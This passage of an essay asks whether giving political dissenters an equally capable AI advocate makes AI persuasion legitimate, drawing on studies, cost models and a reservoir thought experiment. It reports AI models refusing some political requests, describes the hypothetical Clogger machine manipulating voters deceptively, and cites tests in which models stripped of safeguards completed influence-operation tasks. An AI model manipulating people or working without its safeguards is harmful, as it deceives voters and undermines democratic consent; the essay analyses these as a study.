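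Distrust may not protect her either. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their opinions than in other kinds of chatbot, but changed their opinions more after talking to it. People with extreme views may be harder to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from political values. The chatbots changed attitudes overall, but the conversations suggested that participants with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched. The man from the valley might react that way, and would then need an advocate less than the woman does.

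As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have had two frontier AI persuaders argue opposing sides of a question of political values and measured what their listeners thought afterward. A few studies come close. *Bias in the Mirror* (2024) had 20 people rate statements before and after reading debates between copies of GPT-4, to compare the biases of people and models. Shi and colleagues (2024) used an AI to generate debates between several personas on controversial issues, in an attempt to reduce confirmation bias. Neither tested what happens when each side has its own AI trying to persuade the same person.

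The older research on framing suggests that the two AIs might cancel each other out and leave most people with the opinions they had before. It also suggests that they might help people find the side that fits their values, as hearing both considerations did in the rally experiment. Suppose that after hearing both AIs, five dissenters who love the valley oppose the dam more firmly, while five who had opposed it out of habit decide to support it. The average opinion might hardly change, even though all ten people changed theirs. To tell which happened, an experiment would have to measure people's values beforehand and check whether their opinions fitted those values better afterwards.

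A study of equal access would also need to give some dissenters a weaker advocate than the majority's. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both used two copies of the same model in their debates with human judges, so they tested whether a second AI helps but not how capable it has to be. If an advocate half as capable as the majority's protected dissenters nearly as well as an equal one would, dissenters would have a strong claim to an advocate but a much weaker claim to an equal one.

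## Is persuasion legitimate if both sides manipulate equally?

Two equally capable AI persuaders might cancel each other out and leave most dissenters with their original opinions, even if both lied to people, flattered them and frightened them. If parity were enough to make persuasion legitimate, this persuasion would be legitimate too, and there is a good argument that it isn't.

### Clogger and Dogger

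In Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections—And Undermine Democracy*, the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagine a machine called Clogger, which a campaign buys for the sole purpose of making its candidate win. Clogger writes personal messages to millions of voters, tracks how each one responds, and learns by trial and error what is most likely to change a vote.

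Clogger's messages need not be true or about politics. It might send the other candidate's supporters a stream of sports news to bury the political messages they receive, or time advertisements about incontinence to coincide with those messages. It might manipulate people's social media groups so that their friends and family seem to support its candidate. Nobody can tell which tactics it is using, because it is a black box.

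The rival campaign then gets a similar machine, Dogger. Fung and Lessig doubt that either side would give up its machine, and think consultants might see using one as a professional duty. The campaign with the more effective machine wins. People still make speeches and count votes, but Fung and Lessig argue that the election is no longer democratic, because the parties' ideas may have had little to do with how people voted.

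If the two candidates' machines were equally good, neither candidate could win by having the better one. Something else would then decide the result, and what that is depends on how the two machines' influences combine.

Suppose the two sides in the reservoir dispute each use such a machine, and each machine changes the minds of a share p of the people who start on the other side. The number who end up supporting the dam is

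80(1 − p) + 20p = 80 − 60p.

If p is 10%, 74 people support the dam. If p is 45%, 53 do, and if people switch independently, the opponents have about a one in four chance of ending up in the majority, although they started with only 20 people. At 50%, the expected result is a tie however many people each side had at the start, so equal machines of this strength make the decision close to random.

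Parity gives a better result if both machines work on every person and their effects cancel out each time. All 100 people then keep their opinions, and the vote goes as it would have without the machines, but nobody has learned anything. Equal skill was supposed to let people decide by the better reasons, and these machines can change opinions without giving any.

Fung and Lessig may understate how much reasons would matter. In the Levers study, telling an AI to rely on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, so an AI built only to win might often use good arguments. The side with more facts in its favour would then have an advantage, but an unreliable one, because false claims seem to persuade people too.

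### Why equal manipulation still wrongs people

Suppose the two AI advocates' effects on the woman with the water bill cancel out. She opposed the dam before they contacted her, and she still opposes it.

Some definitions imply that nobody has manipulated her. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the political theorist Robert Goodin's definition of manipulation as deceptive influence that goes against what a person would otherwise have chosen. She made the choice she would have made anyway, so neither machine succeeded in manipulating her. Christiano's account implies the same for the same reason.

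But her reasons may have changed even though her conclusion hasn't. She used to doubt the savings figure. The majority's AI has now flattered her into accepting it, and her own advocate has terrified her with an invented story about a dam that burst. If she later learns the story is false, she may start supporting the dam, although her original doubts about the savings were sound.

Other accounts of manipulation focus more on the kind of influence than on where the person ends up. In *Online Manipulation* (2018), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to make decisions. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation targets and exploits people's vulnerabilities, and that it can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy. On this view, two hidden influences on the woman are worse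 than one, even if they push her in opposite directions.

In an earlier article, *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle wrote that a prohibition on manipulation should be a crucial part of any ethics that treats people as ends in themselves. Manipulation wrongs a particular person, so manipulation by the other side doesn't make up for it. If two neighbours secretly read the woman's diary to work out how to persuade her, she has a complaint against both, even if they read equal amounts.

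The objection is especially serious for a majority that wants the dissenters' agreement to count. Noggle points out that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. If the majority's AI manipulated the woman into agreeing, another AI's attempt to manipulate her into refusing does not make her agreement valid.

Still, opposite manipulations sometimes correct each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of patients who are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. If two advisers each used a different description, the patient would hear both and might realise that they mean the same thing. An advocate can also point out a hidden influence, which requires it to be honest and alert but not good at manipulation. This helps less against nagging and guilt trips,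 which people notice anyway. If one AI nags a woman and another makes her feel guilty, she is no freer than if only one of them had tried.

A campaign might reply that a machine can't manipulate anyone because it doesn't intend anything. Noggle's account, as Werner (2024) describes it in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, does require an agent who intentionally influences someone's attitudes. That agent could be the campaign, but the campaign may not know what its machine is doing. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* avoids this difficulty by defining manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains, so technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. On this definition, parity removes the injustice if it is that only the 80 have a powerful AI, but not if it is that an AI lied to the woman.

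### Fighting fire with fire

The philosopher David Estlund gives the best reply to the manipulation objection. His *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (2006) starts from Habermas's ideal of a discussion in which only the better argument counts. Estlund values this ideal because such a discussion would tend to produce good decisions. *How Would Democracy Know*, a chapter of his book *Democratic Authority* (2008), describes a version in which people say only what they think will help others appreciate genuine reasons.

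But Estlund doesn't think citizens should always behave as they would in that discussion. The duty not to interrupt probably lapses once everyone else is interrupting. Similarly, if one side uses its power to win more support than its reasons deserve, opponents who stick to polite argument let that power decide the outcome. They may use some power of their own to offset it. In his example, rich farming groups use campaign money to win votes for subsidies in a legislature. Poorer opponents may protest outside with loudspeakers, although this adds nothing to the argument.

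The aim is to get the result that reasons alone would have produced. Suppose good arguments for the dam would convince five of the 20 dissenters, and manipulation by the majority's AI would convince eight more. If the dissenters' advocate manipulates those eight enough to keep them from switching, only five dissenters change their minds, so equal manipulation achieves the aim in this case.

However, Estlund gives this permission only to the disadvantaged side, so it might excuse the dissenters' advocate but not the majority's AI, which caused the problem. The proposal needs to excuse the majority's AI, because parity is supposed to make the majority's persuasion legitimate.

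The response must also be proportionate. Estlund allows people to respond in kind, but not with far more force than they face. They also may not suppress a message so thoroughly that the public never hears it, or simply pursue their own selfish or sectarian interests. To respect these limits, the advocate would have to know roughly how many people the manipulation had affected. If it kept 13 dissenters from switching instead of just eight, it would also stop the five who had good reasons to change their minds.

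Even a well-judged response doesn't restore reasoned discussion. If two people point guns at each other, each threat loses some of its force, but they aren't reasoning with each other. Estlund accepts this because he is defending the likely result. His view therefore doesn't remove the woman's complaint about how the two AIs treated her.

The dissenter may have a more serious complaint against her own advocate than against the majority's AI. Estlund's protesters use their loudspeakers against political opponents, whereas a manipulative advocate deceives the person it represents. If she knew that the majority's AI would flatter her, she could tell her advocate to frighten her without limit. But then her consent, much more than equality between the two sides, would justify the advocate's manipulation.

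Estlund also thinks that legislatures and courts should keep to stricter standards than ordinary politics. In a legislature, it is clearer where the rules apply, the members are few and easy to watch, and the public can punish them for bad behaviour. Members can also speak more freely elsewhere. Some of these reasons fit AI advocates well. Two AI systems could hold all the private conversations about the reservoir, and an inspector could read the records, which would be much harder with thousands of human campaigners. So Estlund's reasoning suggests holding AI advocates to a higher standard than human protesters.

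Estlund does not value equality for its own sake, either. In his book, he imagines a city of 200,000 voters where a strict equality rule limits everyone to $5 of political spending. He then lets people buy up to five $50 campaign vouchers at steeply rising prices, and uses the surplus to give every other voter a voucher worth about $14. Nobody now contributes less than $19, the biggest spenders contribute $255, and total spending rises from $1 million to more than $5 million. He argues that extra participation can justify some inequality because it may lead to better decisions. By the same reasoning, the 20 might be better off with an excellent advocate, even if the majority's was slightly better, than if both sides had equally poor ones.

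### The right to decline

A dissenter may not want anyone to argue with him at all. The man who grew up in the valley might have heard enough about the dam. If the majority's AI calls him every evening, giving him an advocate adds a second AI that talks to him about the dam, when he wanted neither.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions recent work on a right to mental integrity and on a right against manipulation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes. But a right against manipulation wouldn't protect the man from an AI that gave him honest reasons every evening. A better basis for his refusal is that he decides how to spend his time and attention, just as he may close his front door on a polite and truthful canvasser.

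Mill might object that someone who refuses to hear the other side doesn't properly understand his own. The man also votes on a reservoir that affects 99 other people, so perhaps he owes them a hearing. But he could give them one by reading their published case or attending a public meeting. A duty to talk privately with an AI that never gets tired would be much larger. And the 80 can build the reservoir without changing his mind, because they can outvote him.

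A general right to decline also has a disadvantage for the dissenters. The 80 could use it to refuse every conversation with the campaigning advocate, and the 20 would have no chance of becoming a majority. Public meetings where both sides speak would reduce this problem if some of the 80 attended.

An advocate could make the right easier to use by taking the majority's calls and refusing them on the man's behalf. But this would only work if the majority's AI had to accept the refusal. Otherwise it could keep looking for another way to reach him.

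In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK about how they regard this sort of contact. Each person named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The descriptions differed in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade people, and whether it used a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The table shows how much each difference changed people's answers on scales from 1 to 7.

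| What people rated | Persuading instead of informing (US, UK) | AI instead of a human (US, UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.02, −0.03 |
| Threat to their freedom | +0.87, +0.79 | +0.19, +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50, −0.57 | −0.58, −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30, −0.31 | −0.44, −0.31 |
| Plans to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42, +0.56 | +0.38, +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38, +0.40 | +0.55, +0.48 |

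Every effect was statistically clear except three of the four on willingness to take part. People considered an AI less acceptable than a human but were no less willing to talk to it. So a dissenter's agreement to a conversation is weak evidence that she approves of the practice.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people to object to AI persuasion more than their separate objections to persuasion and to AI would predict. They found no sign of this in the US and some signs of the opposite in the UK. People also objected to an AI meant only to inform them. Giving a dissenter her own advocate would not answer that objection, because the advocate is also an AI, though she might mind it less if she had chosen it.

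Respondents were reacting to a short description, and people might judge a real conversation differently. The survey also didn't offer anyone an advocate, so it can't show whether parity would make AI persuasion more acceptable. In any case, an unpopular practice can still be legitimate.

### Three rival standards

If parity between the sides doesn't determine whether persuasion is legitimate, some other standard must. Three candidates are prior consent, limits on method, and comparison with what happens in balanced discussions.

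Requiring **prior consent** would let the majority's AI argue only with dissenters who had agreed to it in advance. This protects the man who wants to be left alone, and it also permits persuasion without parity. If the woman with the water bill asks the majority's AI to make its best case, she has no obvious grounds to complain when it does.

But consent has to be informed, which is difficult with a machine like Clogger because nobody knows what it will do. Fung and Lessig suggest that campaign messages should disclose that an AI wrote them, and perhaps why it sent them. For instance, a message might include Clogger's estimate that reading it will raise your chance of voting for Sam Jones by 0.0002%. Even a well-informed person who agrees to a conversation hasn't agreed to be lied to. And if the AI manipulated her into agreeing, her consent doesn't count.

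**Limits on method** would prohibit certain ways of persuading people, no matter who used them or how well equipped the other side was. Fung and Lessig want to deny campaign machines the personal data they need to target people, and think election authorities could try to ban or severely regulate the machines. They admit that many leading academics think the American free speech tradition rules this out, but they see no reason the Constitution should protect what a machine produces. The EU's AI Act has rules against harmful manipulation.

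This standard forbids both sides from lying, even if they are equally good at it. It also allows the doctor with accurate figures to talk her patient out of a useless operation without bringing in a rival doctor. However, somebody has to decide which methods are manipulative, and philosophers don't agree on a definition. A rule that only required honesty would also allow the persuader to tell the woman about her bill and leave out the farms.

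**Comparison with deliberation** is a way to judge an AI's influence by checking whether it changes people's opinions much as deliberation does. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same questions again. If an AI changes opinions in a similar way, Hewitt and colleagues treat that as some evidence that its influence is acceptable. This method doesn't require agreement in advance on which opinions are correct.

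Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed one of 12 policy topics that earlier deliberative polls had covered, while a control group talked about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average changes in opinion after discussing policy with an AI were positively correlated with the changes in the polls. The control group showed no such correlation. But unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not bring the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans closer together. The researchers suggest that the AIs may have told people what they wanted to hear.

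The AIs in this study were discussion partners that nobody had told to persuade people, so the result can't be used to defend the majority's AI. A correlation can also miss serious problems, because it would be just as strong if an AI moved every opinion in the same direction as a poll but three times as far. An average can also hide how an AI affected individuals. Suppose balanced discussion would make the 20 dissenters one point more favourable to the dam on a ten-point scale. An AI could produce the same average by lying to ten of them, making them four points more favourable, and annoying the other ten, making them two points less favourable.

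The standard also needs a recent deliberative poll on the same question, and nobody has held one about the reservoir. If the town held one, it might prefer to rely on the poll directly. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the briefing material, that polls go out of date, and that an AI might sometimes influence people for the better in ways that a poll did not. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

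The table shows how the standards would judge four versions of the reservoir case.

| What happens | Parity | Prior consent | Limits on method | Comparison with deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 invite the majority's AI, which tells them only true facts that favour the dam. They have no advocates. | Fails | Passes | Passes if the rules require only honesty | Fails if opinions move differently from in a balanced discussion |
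| Two equally capable AIs contact the 20 uninvited and lie to them. | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes if the lies cancel out and discussion would have changed nothing |
| Two equal AIs are honest, but the majority's keeps calling after the 20 ask it to stop. | Passes | Fails | Fails only if the rules cover nagging | Probably passes |
| The 20 ask a single AI for a balanced account, and it gives them one. | Fails | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |

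Parity seems to give the wrong answer in the last three cases. It allows the lies and the unwanted calls, and it rules out a balanced account that the dissenters asked for. It does best in the first case, where everything the majority's AI tells people is true and they agreed to listen. A duty to disclose unfavourable facts, like the one lawyers have when only one side is present, could cover that case too, but the woman might never know if the AI broke it. An honest advocate with access to the same information could tell her, which is a good reason to give her one even if equality alone justifies nothing.

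## Can dissenters get an equally capable advocate, and keep it?

To match the reservoir's 80 supporters, its 20 opponents need a model as good as the majority's, enough money to run it, and a supplier that lets it argue against the dam. They need to keep all three throughout the majority's campaign, even if some of them change sides.

### What an advocate costs

Skilled human persuaders are expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the professional canvassers in their experiments £140 an hour. Nobody has to pay an AI wages, and Sharp and colleagues note that the cost of running AI models has been falling. An answering advocate only has to talk to one person about one reservoir, so it may soon cost little enough that every dissenter can have one.

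But the best models may stay expensive. Sharp and colleagues point out that more capable models usually cost more per word, that harder tasks need more words, and that companies can keep stronger reasoning and faster replies for premium customers. They expect most people to have basic agents, while access to the most valuable uses remains unequal. A cheaper model might still be good enough for tasks where extra ability adds little. Persuasion may partly be such a task, since training a model with far more computing power made it only a little more persuasive in the Levers study.

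A campaigning advocate costs each dissenter much more than the majority's AI costs each of its members. If each conversation costs £1, the 80 people in the majority can reach all 20 dissenters for £20, or 25p each. The dissenters need £80 to reach everyone in the majority, or £4 each, which is 16 times as much. Cheaper AI lowers both bills but leaves the ratio the same. The AI may be the smallest expense, because most people ignore invitations to discuss politics with a chatbot. If finding each willing listener cost £50, each member of the majority would pay £12.50 for the search and each dissenter would pay £200.

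AI could help the dissenters raise the money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21p, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p. When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave, so the dissenters would have to keep asking. The researchers suggest that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, but the majority can use the same AI to raise money.

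### Whether the best model is for sale

Dissenters with enough money may still be unable to buy an equally capable advocate, because developers sometimes offer a new model only to selected organisations at first, or keep it for themselves. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI listed a mathematics system from Google DeepMind that the company had not released. Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments might also allow companies to export only weaker versions of their agents. If the 80 are on a supplier's list of early customers and the 20 aren't, the dissenters will face an AI they can't yet buy.

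A supplier can also give two customers the same model with different restrictions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of whether its models could plan and run political influence operations by themselves. With safeguards and training in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half, although Anthropic thinks they would still need a lot of human direction in practice. An honest campaign doesn't need the fake personas used in such operations, but the result shows that what customers can do with the same model may depend heavily on its restrictions.

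Dissenters who can't rely on a supplier can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI, the best of these lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the gap doesn't seem to be closing.

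The lag is longer on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says some tests might exaggerate the gap because outside companies hosting an open model may run it badly.

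Nobody has measured how far open models lag in persuasiveness. The Levers study offers a rough guide. It compared two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart and found that the newer one shifted opinion by 3.5 points more. If open models trail by about as much, the 20 would have a noticeably weaker but still useful advocate. Waiting won't remove the difference, because the majority will have upgraded by the time open models match its current AI.

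Sharp and colleagues note that people who download a model also need computing power, engineers and experience to use it well, all of which a richer side can buy more easily. Dissenters could instead pay a supplier to run the model, but the supplier could then change it or cut them off. Many of the strongest open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, come from Chinese companies, whose government requires them to restrict some political content. That is unlikely to matter for the reservoir, but it would matter to dissenters who want to criticise the Chinese government.

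### Who decides what the AI will argue

Suppose the 80 and the 20 both have full access to the best model available. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the company that supplies it. The supplier can decide which positions the model will argue for, so it can favour one side even if both have equal access. If the model argues vigorously for dams but becomes vague when asked to criticise a water authority, the 80 gain an advantage they never asked for.

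McKenna thinks it is a problem for a few powerful actors to dominate public argument, even if they mean well. A company that sincerely believed in hydropower could distort the debate just as much as one that owned shares in the dam.

Models do treat some positions differently. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* describes a test in which the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked ten widely used models to write material criticising governments and political leaders. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was one of five repressive governments, including those of China and Saudi Arabia, as when it was one of five permissive ones, including those of Japan and the United States. This ratio doesn't show how often the models refused overall. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that products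 built on these models may spread the restrictions without anyone intending it. Because dissenters often want to criticise governments, the bias affects the requests where it can harm them most.

A refusal is at least easy to notice. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reports that Princeton researchers asked models to write social media posts opposing particular views, and some models instead wrote posts supporting those views 22% of the time. If the 20 let a campaigning advocate post unchecked, it could end up arguing for the dam.

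Developers test for political bias themselves. Anthropic gives its models pairs of requests that express opposing political views and checks whether the answers are equally thorough. A model scores badly if it writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other. In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has published its method and questions, so outsiders can repeat the test.

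These scores are encouraging, but they don't show that a model would be an equally good advocate for both sides. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Results also depend on which model marks the answers. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, OpenAI's GPT-5 marked 250 of the prompts as a check on the usual marker, Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed when one answer, though polite and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked. An advocate like that would leave the woman with the water bill without an argument. Two equally thorough essays also need not be equally persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude moved people further towards liberal positions than towards conservative ones.

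Some of what developers do to make a model neutral could make it a worse advocate. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post investigation in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Presenting both sides is useful in a source of information, but a lawyer who did it would serve her client poorly. In 2025, xAI's instructions for its Grok model went further by allowing it to ignore a user who demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question. A dissenter needs a model that will argue for her side when she asks it to, and will do the same for her opponents. Anthropic's paired requests come closer to testing this than the Washington Post's investigation does.

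A supplier's rules on elections also affect what a campaigning advocate may do. Anthropic bans deceptive political campaigns, fake content meant to influence political debate, and misleading information about voting. It allows ordinary campaign material, and says that Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests in a test that mixed legitimate and harmful ones. An open campaign for the valley should have no trouble. The risk is greater for a dissenter who needs to hide her identity, like the low-power participants in the group-chat experiment whose messages an AI posted as its own. The automated systems that look for violations might mistake this protection for a fake persona. An account suspended by mistake a week before the vote would hurt the 20 more than the 80, who could more easily pay for a replacement.

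An AI company that fears the government might become reluctant to help the government's opponents. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes that critics on the right accuse AI companies of building models biased against conservatives, which makes anything the companies do about elections risky for them. Outside monitoring would make any reluctance to help dissenters harder to hide. SpeechMap, an open research project, tracks how models respond to requests for help with controversial speech and publishes its data, so dissenters can check a model before they depend on it.

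### Ways to close the gap

**Public funding** could give every dissenter a good advocate. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that all citizens are entitled to AI agents good enough to be really useful, even if other people have better ones. They connect it to Rawls's idea of primary goods, things people need whatever their aims in life. Like the standard courts apply to legal aid, this guarantees adequacy rather than parity. A fixed standard would soon fall behind the majority's AI, but a government could set the standard at the best open-weight model available at any given time. On Epoch AI's figures, dissenters would then stay about four months behind.

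If the 80 control the government, the 20 may not trust an advocate that the government built. Sharp and colleagues also warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard to switch. Vouchers that dissenters could spend with any supplier would reduce both problems. Philadelphia's public defenders are a hopeful precedent, since they did well for their clients against the state even though their salaries came from public money.

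**Matching** would require the majority to use an AI no better than the dissenters'. The four-month lag makes this a small sacrifice. If the 80 agreed to use only an open-weight model for persuasion, they would have roughly what they could have bought four months earlier. Sharp and colleagues worry that limits on agents' power could hold back innovation, but a limit on persuasion alone would still let the 80 use the most advanced model to design the dam. The limit would be hard to enforce, though, because nobody can reliably tell from a conversation which model wrote the replies, or how many drafts each reply was chosen from. An inspector would need access to the majority's records.

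**Open models** do more to give dissenters control of their advocate than to ensure its quality. Once the 20 have downloaded a model, no company can take it back or stop them from using it to criticise the water authority, and they can retrain it if it refuses. But the company can stop releasing new versions. A policy of open release would also expose the dissenters to a less scrupulous majority, which could remove the safeguards from its own copy just as easily as the 20 could retrain theirs.

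**Duties on suppliers** could deal with discrimination directly. A supplier that let people use its model to argue for the dam would have to let them use it to argue against the dam, equally well and on the same terms. Like the American equal-time rule, such a duty could lead to silence. An AI company might refuse to discuss reservoirs, which would leave the 80 with their lead. The law would also have to settle who counts as a side, and whether a supplier must help someone argue that vaccines cause autism.

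*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can approximate neutrality but not fully achieve it, and proposes eight techniques for approximating it. McKenna is less hopeful about rules of this kind. He thinks that even if everyone agreed on the conditions for using persuasive AI fairly, they would disagree about whether a particular use met them, so the conditions would become another source of dispute. A law would leave less to dispute if it only required suppliers to publish how often their models refuse paired requests from opposite sides, and let customers judge the results.

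Dissenters may also need rights against companies that can keep an advocate from reaching its audience. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how websites block AI agents or give them worse service, often secretly, and ban automated access in their terms of use. In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a court's preliminary order leaned towards requiring the website's permission as well as the user's. The paper proposes three principles: people should normally be able to give an agent whatever access they have themselves; websites and agents should be open about what they are doing; and websites should restrict agents only to prevent specific harms, and no more than necessary.

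The principle of delegation would help an answering advocate a great deal. If the woman with the water bill is entitled to read what the majority's AI sends her, her own AI could read it too, whatever app it arrived in. The principle would help a campaigning advocate less. She may write to her neighbours herself, but it doesn't follow that she may have an AI write to all 80 of them every evening, and a website could reasonably object to the volume.

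### How the numbers change

Even if the advocates are equally capable, the dissenters may gain or lose supporters depending on how many conversations each side has. Suppose every conversation has a 5% chance of converting an opponent, regardless of who is right. This figure is invented and is lower than the rates in experiments that paid people to take part. A person who has n conversations changes sides with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

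Suppose a group has 80 people in the majority and 20 dissenters, and each conversation with the other side's AI has a 5% chance of changing a person's mind. If everyone has one conversation, the dissenters lose one person and gain four on average. If each side instead gets 40 conversations, the majority's AI can talk to every dissenter twice, while the dissenters' AI can talk to only half of the majority. If every person pays for one conversation, the majority can afford 80 and the dissenters only 20. The majority's AI can then talk to each dissenter four times, which gives each dissenter an 18.5% chance of switching (1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185).

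| What is equal | Dissenters lost | Dissenters gained | Dissenters after one round | Dissenters after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears the other side once | 1 | 4 | 23 | 32 |
| Each side has 40 conversations | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Each member funds one conversation | 3.7 | 1 | 17.3 | 5 |

These are averages, and real results would vary by chance. But the differences are large, considering that the advocates are equally good in every row.

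When everyone hears the other side, the groups drift towards 50/50. The distance from an even split shrinks by a tenth each round, because the larger group always loses more people. The dissenters can grow even with a weaker case. If the majority's AI converts 6% of its listeners and the dissenters' advocate only 3%, the 20 dissenters lose 1.2 people in the first round but gain 2.4. They eventually settle at a third of the population, where each side loses two people per round. The final split depends on how convincing each case is, not on the majority's original lead. That is attractive if the 80 got their lead from a one-sided newspaper, but much less so if they got it by studying the question carefully for years.

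If each side gets 40 conversations, the groups stay almost exactly the same size, with dissenters gaining about one person after 20 rounds. A majority that already has the votes could easily accept this, but dissenters who hope to win might think it gives them too little.

Letting each member fund one conversation eliminates the minority, even though it sounds fairest to individuals because everyone contributes the same amount and gets the same amount of advocacy. Each dissenter who changes sides moves her contribution to the majority, so the remaining dissenters face more conversations with less money to reply. After seven rounds, fewer than one dissenter is left on average.

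Real opinions change less easily than this. The man who grew up in the valley may never change his mind, and most people would ignore most invitations. Much of the effect of a conversation also fades within months, so converts may return to their earlier views. Fading would slow all three processes, but it would also give an advantage to whichever side had the resources to keep talking.

### What the majority gains

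The 80 can outvote the dissenters, so they gain from parity mainly if they want the dissenters' agreement to count. A majority that only wants the objections to stop has no such reason to maintain parity, because it can end the objections faster by letting the dissenters' advocates run out of money.

Parity also helps the majority find its own mistakes. If the savings figure is wrong, the 80 would presumably want to know before they pay for a dam. But some of them, such as a builder who hopes for the contract, may care more about the project than about the figure, and they may also be running the campaign.

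The majority's incentives get worse when parity threatens its power to decide, so it is most likely to support equality when the decision would stay the same. Suppose the town's rules require 75 votes to flood the valley. If everyone heard the other side once per round, two rounds would shrink the majority from 80 to about 74, and it would lose the reservoir. It would therefore have good reason to prefer 40 conversations each, or none.

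People might also maintain parity because they expect to need it themselves. Some of the 80 may be outnumbered on next year's school budget and want their own advocate then. This incentive works well when majorities shift from one issue to the next, but badly for a religious or ethnic minority that loses on almost everything, because the majority never expects to trade places with it. Such a group needs protection that doesn't depend on the majority's goodwill.

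### Making equality last

Each dissenter's share of the cost of reaching the whole majority rises quickly as dissenters become fewer. If a conversation costs £1, 20 dissenters would each pay £4 to reach the other 80 people, ten would each pay £9 to reach 90, and five would each pay £19 to reach 95. Funding a group by its number of supporters would therefore leave it with too little when it most needs the money. A fixed grant to each side, like those for lead campaigns in UK referendums, would avoid this. It would also give a group of two as much as a group of 20, so the town might want to set a minimum size for new groups but let an existing group keep its grant if it shrinks.

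Losing an advocate is worse for people who have come to depend on it. Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer alternatives to rely more on their agents, which would make them more vulnerable to interruptions in service. If the 20 let an AI do all their arguing for three years and the town then cancels it, they may be less able to defend the valley than if they had never had it. If the advocate explained its reasoning, the woman could learn to question a savings figure herself, and she would still have that skill if the town cancelled the service.

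The majority can also use persuasion against parity. Suppose the town protects the advocates with a rule that takes 85 of its 100 people to repeal, so the majority of 80 can't repeal it alone. If each member could fund one conversation about whether to keep the rule, two rounds would bring the number in favour of repeal to about 86, even if every dissenter had wanted to keep it at first. The protection therefore has to cover arguments about the protection itself. Otherwise, the majority's AI can persuade the dissenters to give up their advocates before it raises the subject of the dam.

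The contract with the AI supplier could also help protect the 20's access. The 80 might buy their AI on terms that require the supplier to offer the 20 the same model at the same price, and to suspend both sides if it suspends either. The 80 would then have a reason to object if the supplier cut off the 20. This would help less near the end of a campaign, when suspending both sides would suit the 80.

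The town could also penalize breaking the rule by voiding any agreement the dissenters gave without their advocates. Before the 80 could rely on the dissenters' agreement, for instance to pay the farmers less, a court would check that the dissenters had kept their advocates throughout. This would give the majority a reason to keep the advocates equally capable whenever it wanted to use a dissenter's consent, and it wouldn't depend on her noticing that anything was wrong. It wouldn't help her in the ordinary case, where the 80 outvote her and don't need her consent.

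The timing of a parity rule may matter as much as its design. Sharp and colleagues apply the Collingridge dilemma to unequal AI agents. Governments that regulate a technology early don't know enough about it, but if they wait, it becomes too entrenched to change. Acting early also has a political advantage, because before anyone has proposed a reservoir, the woman with the water bill and her neighbours can't know which of them will be among the 80 and which among the 20.
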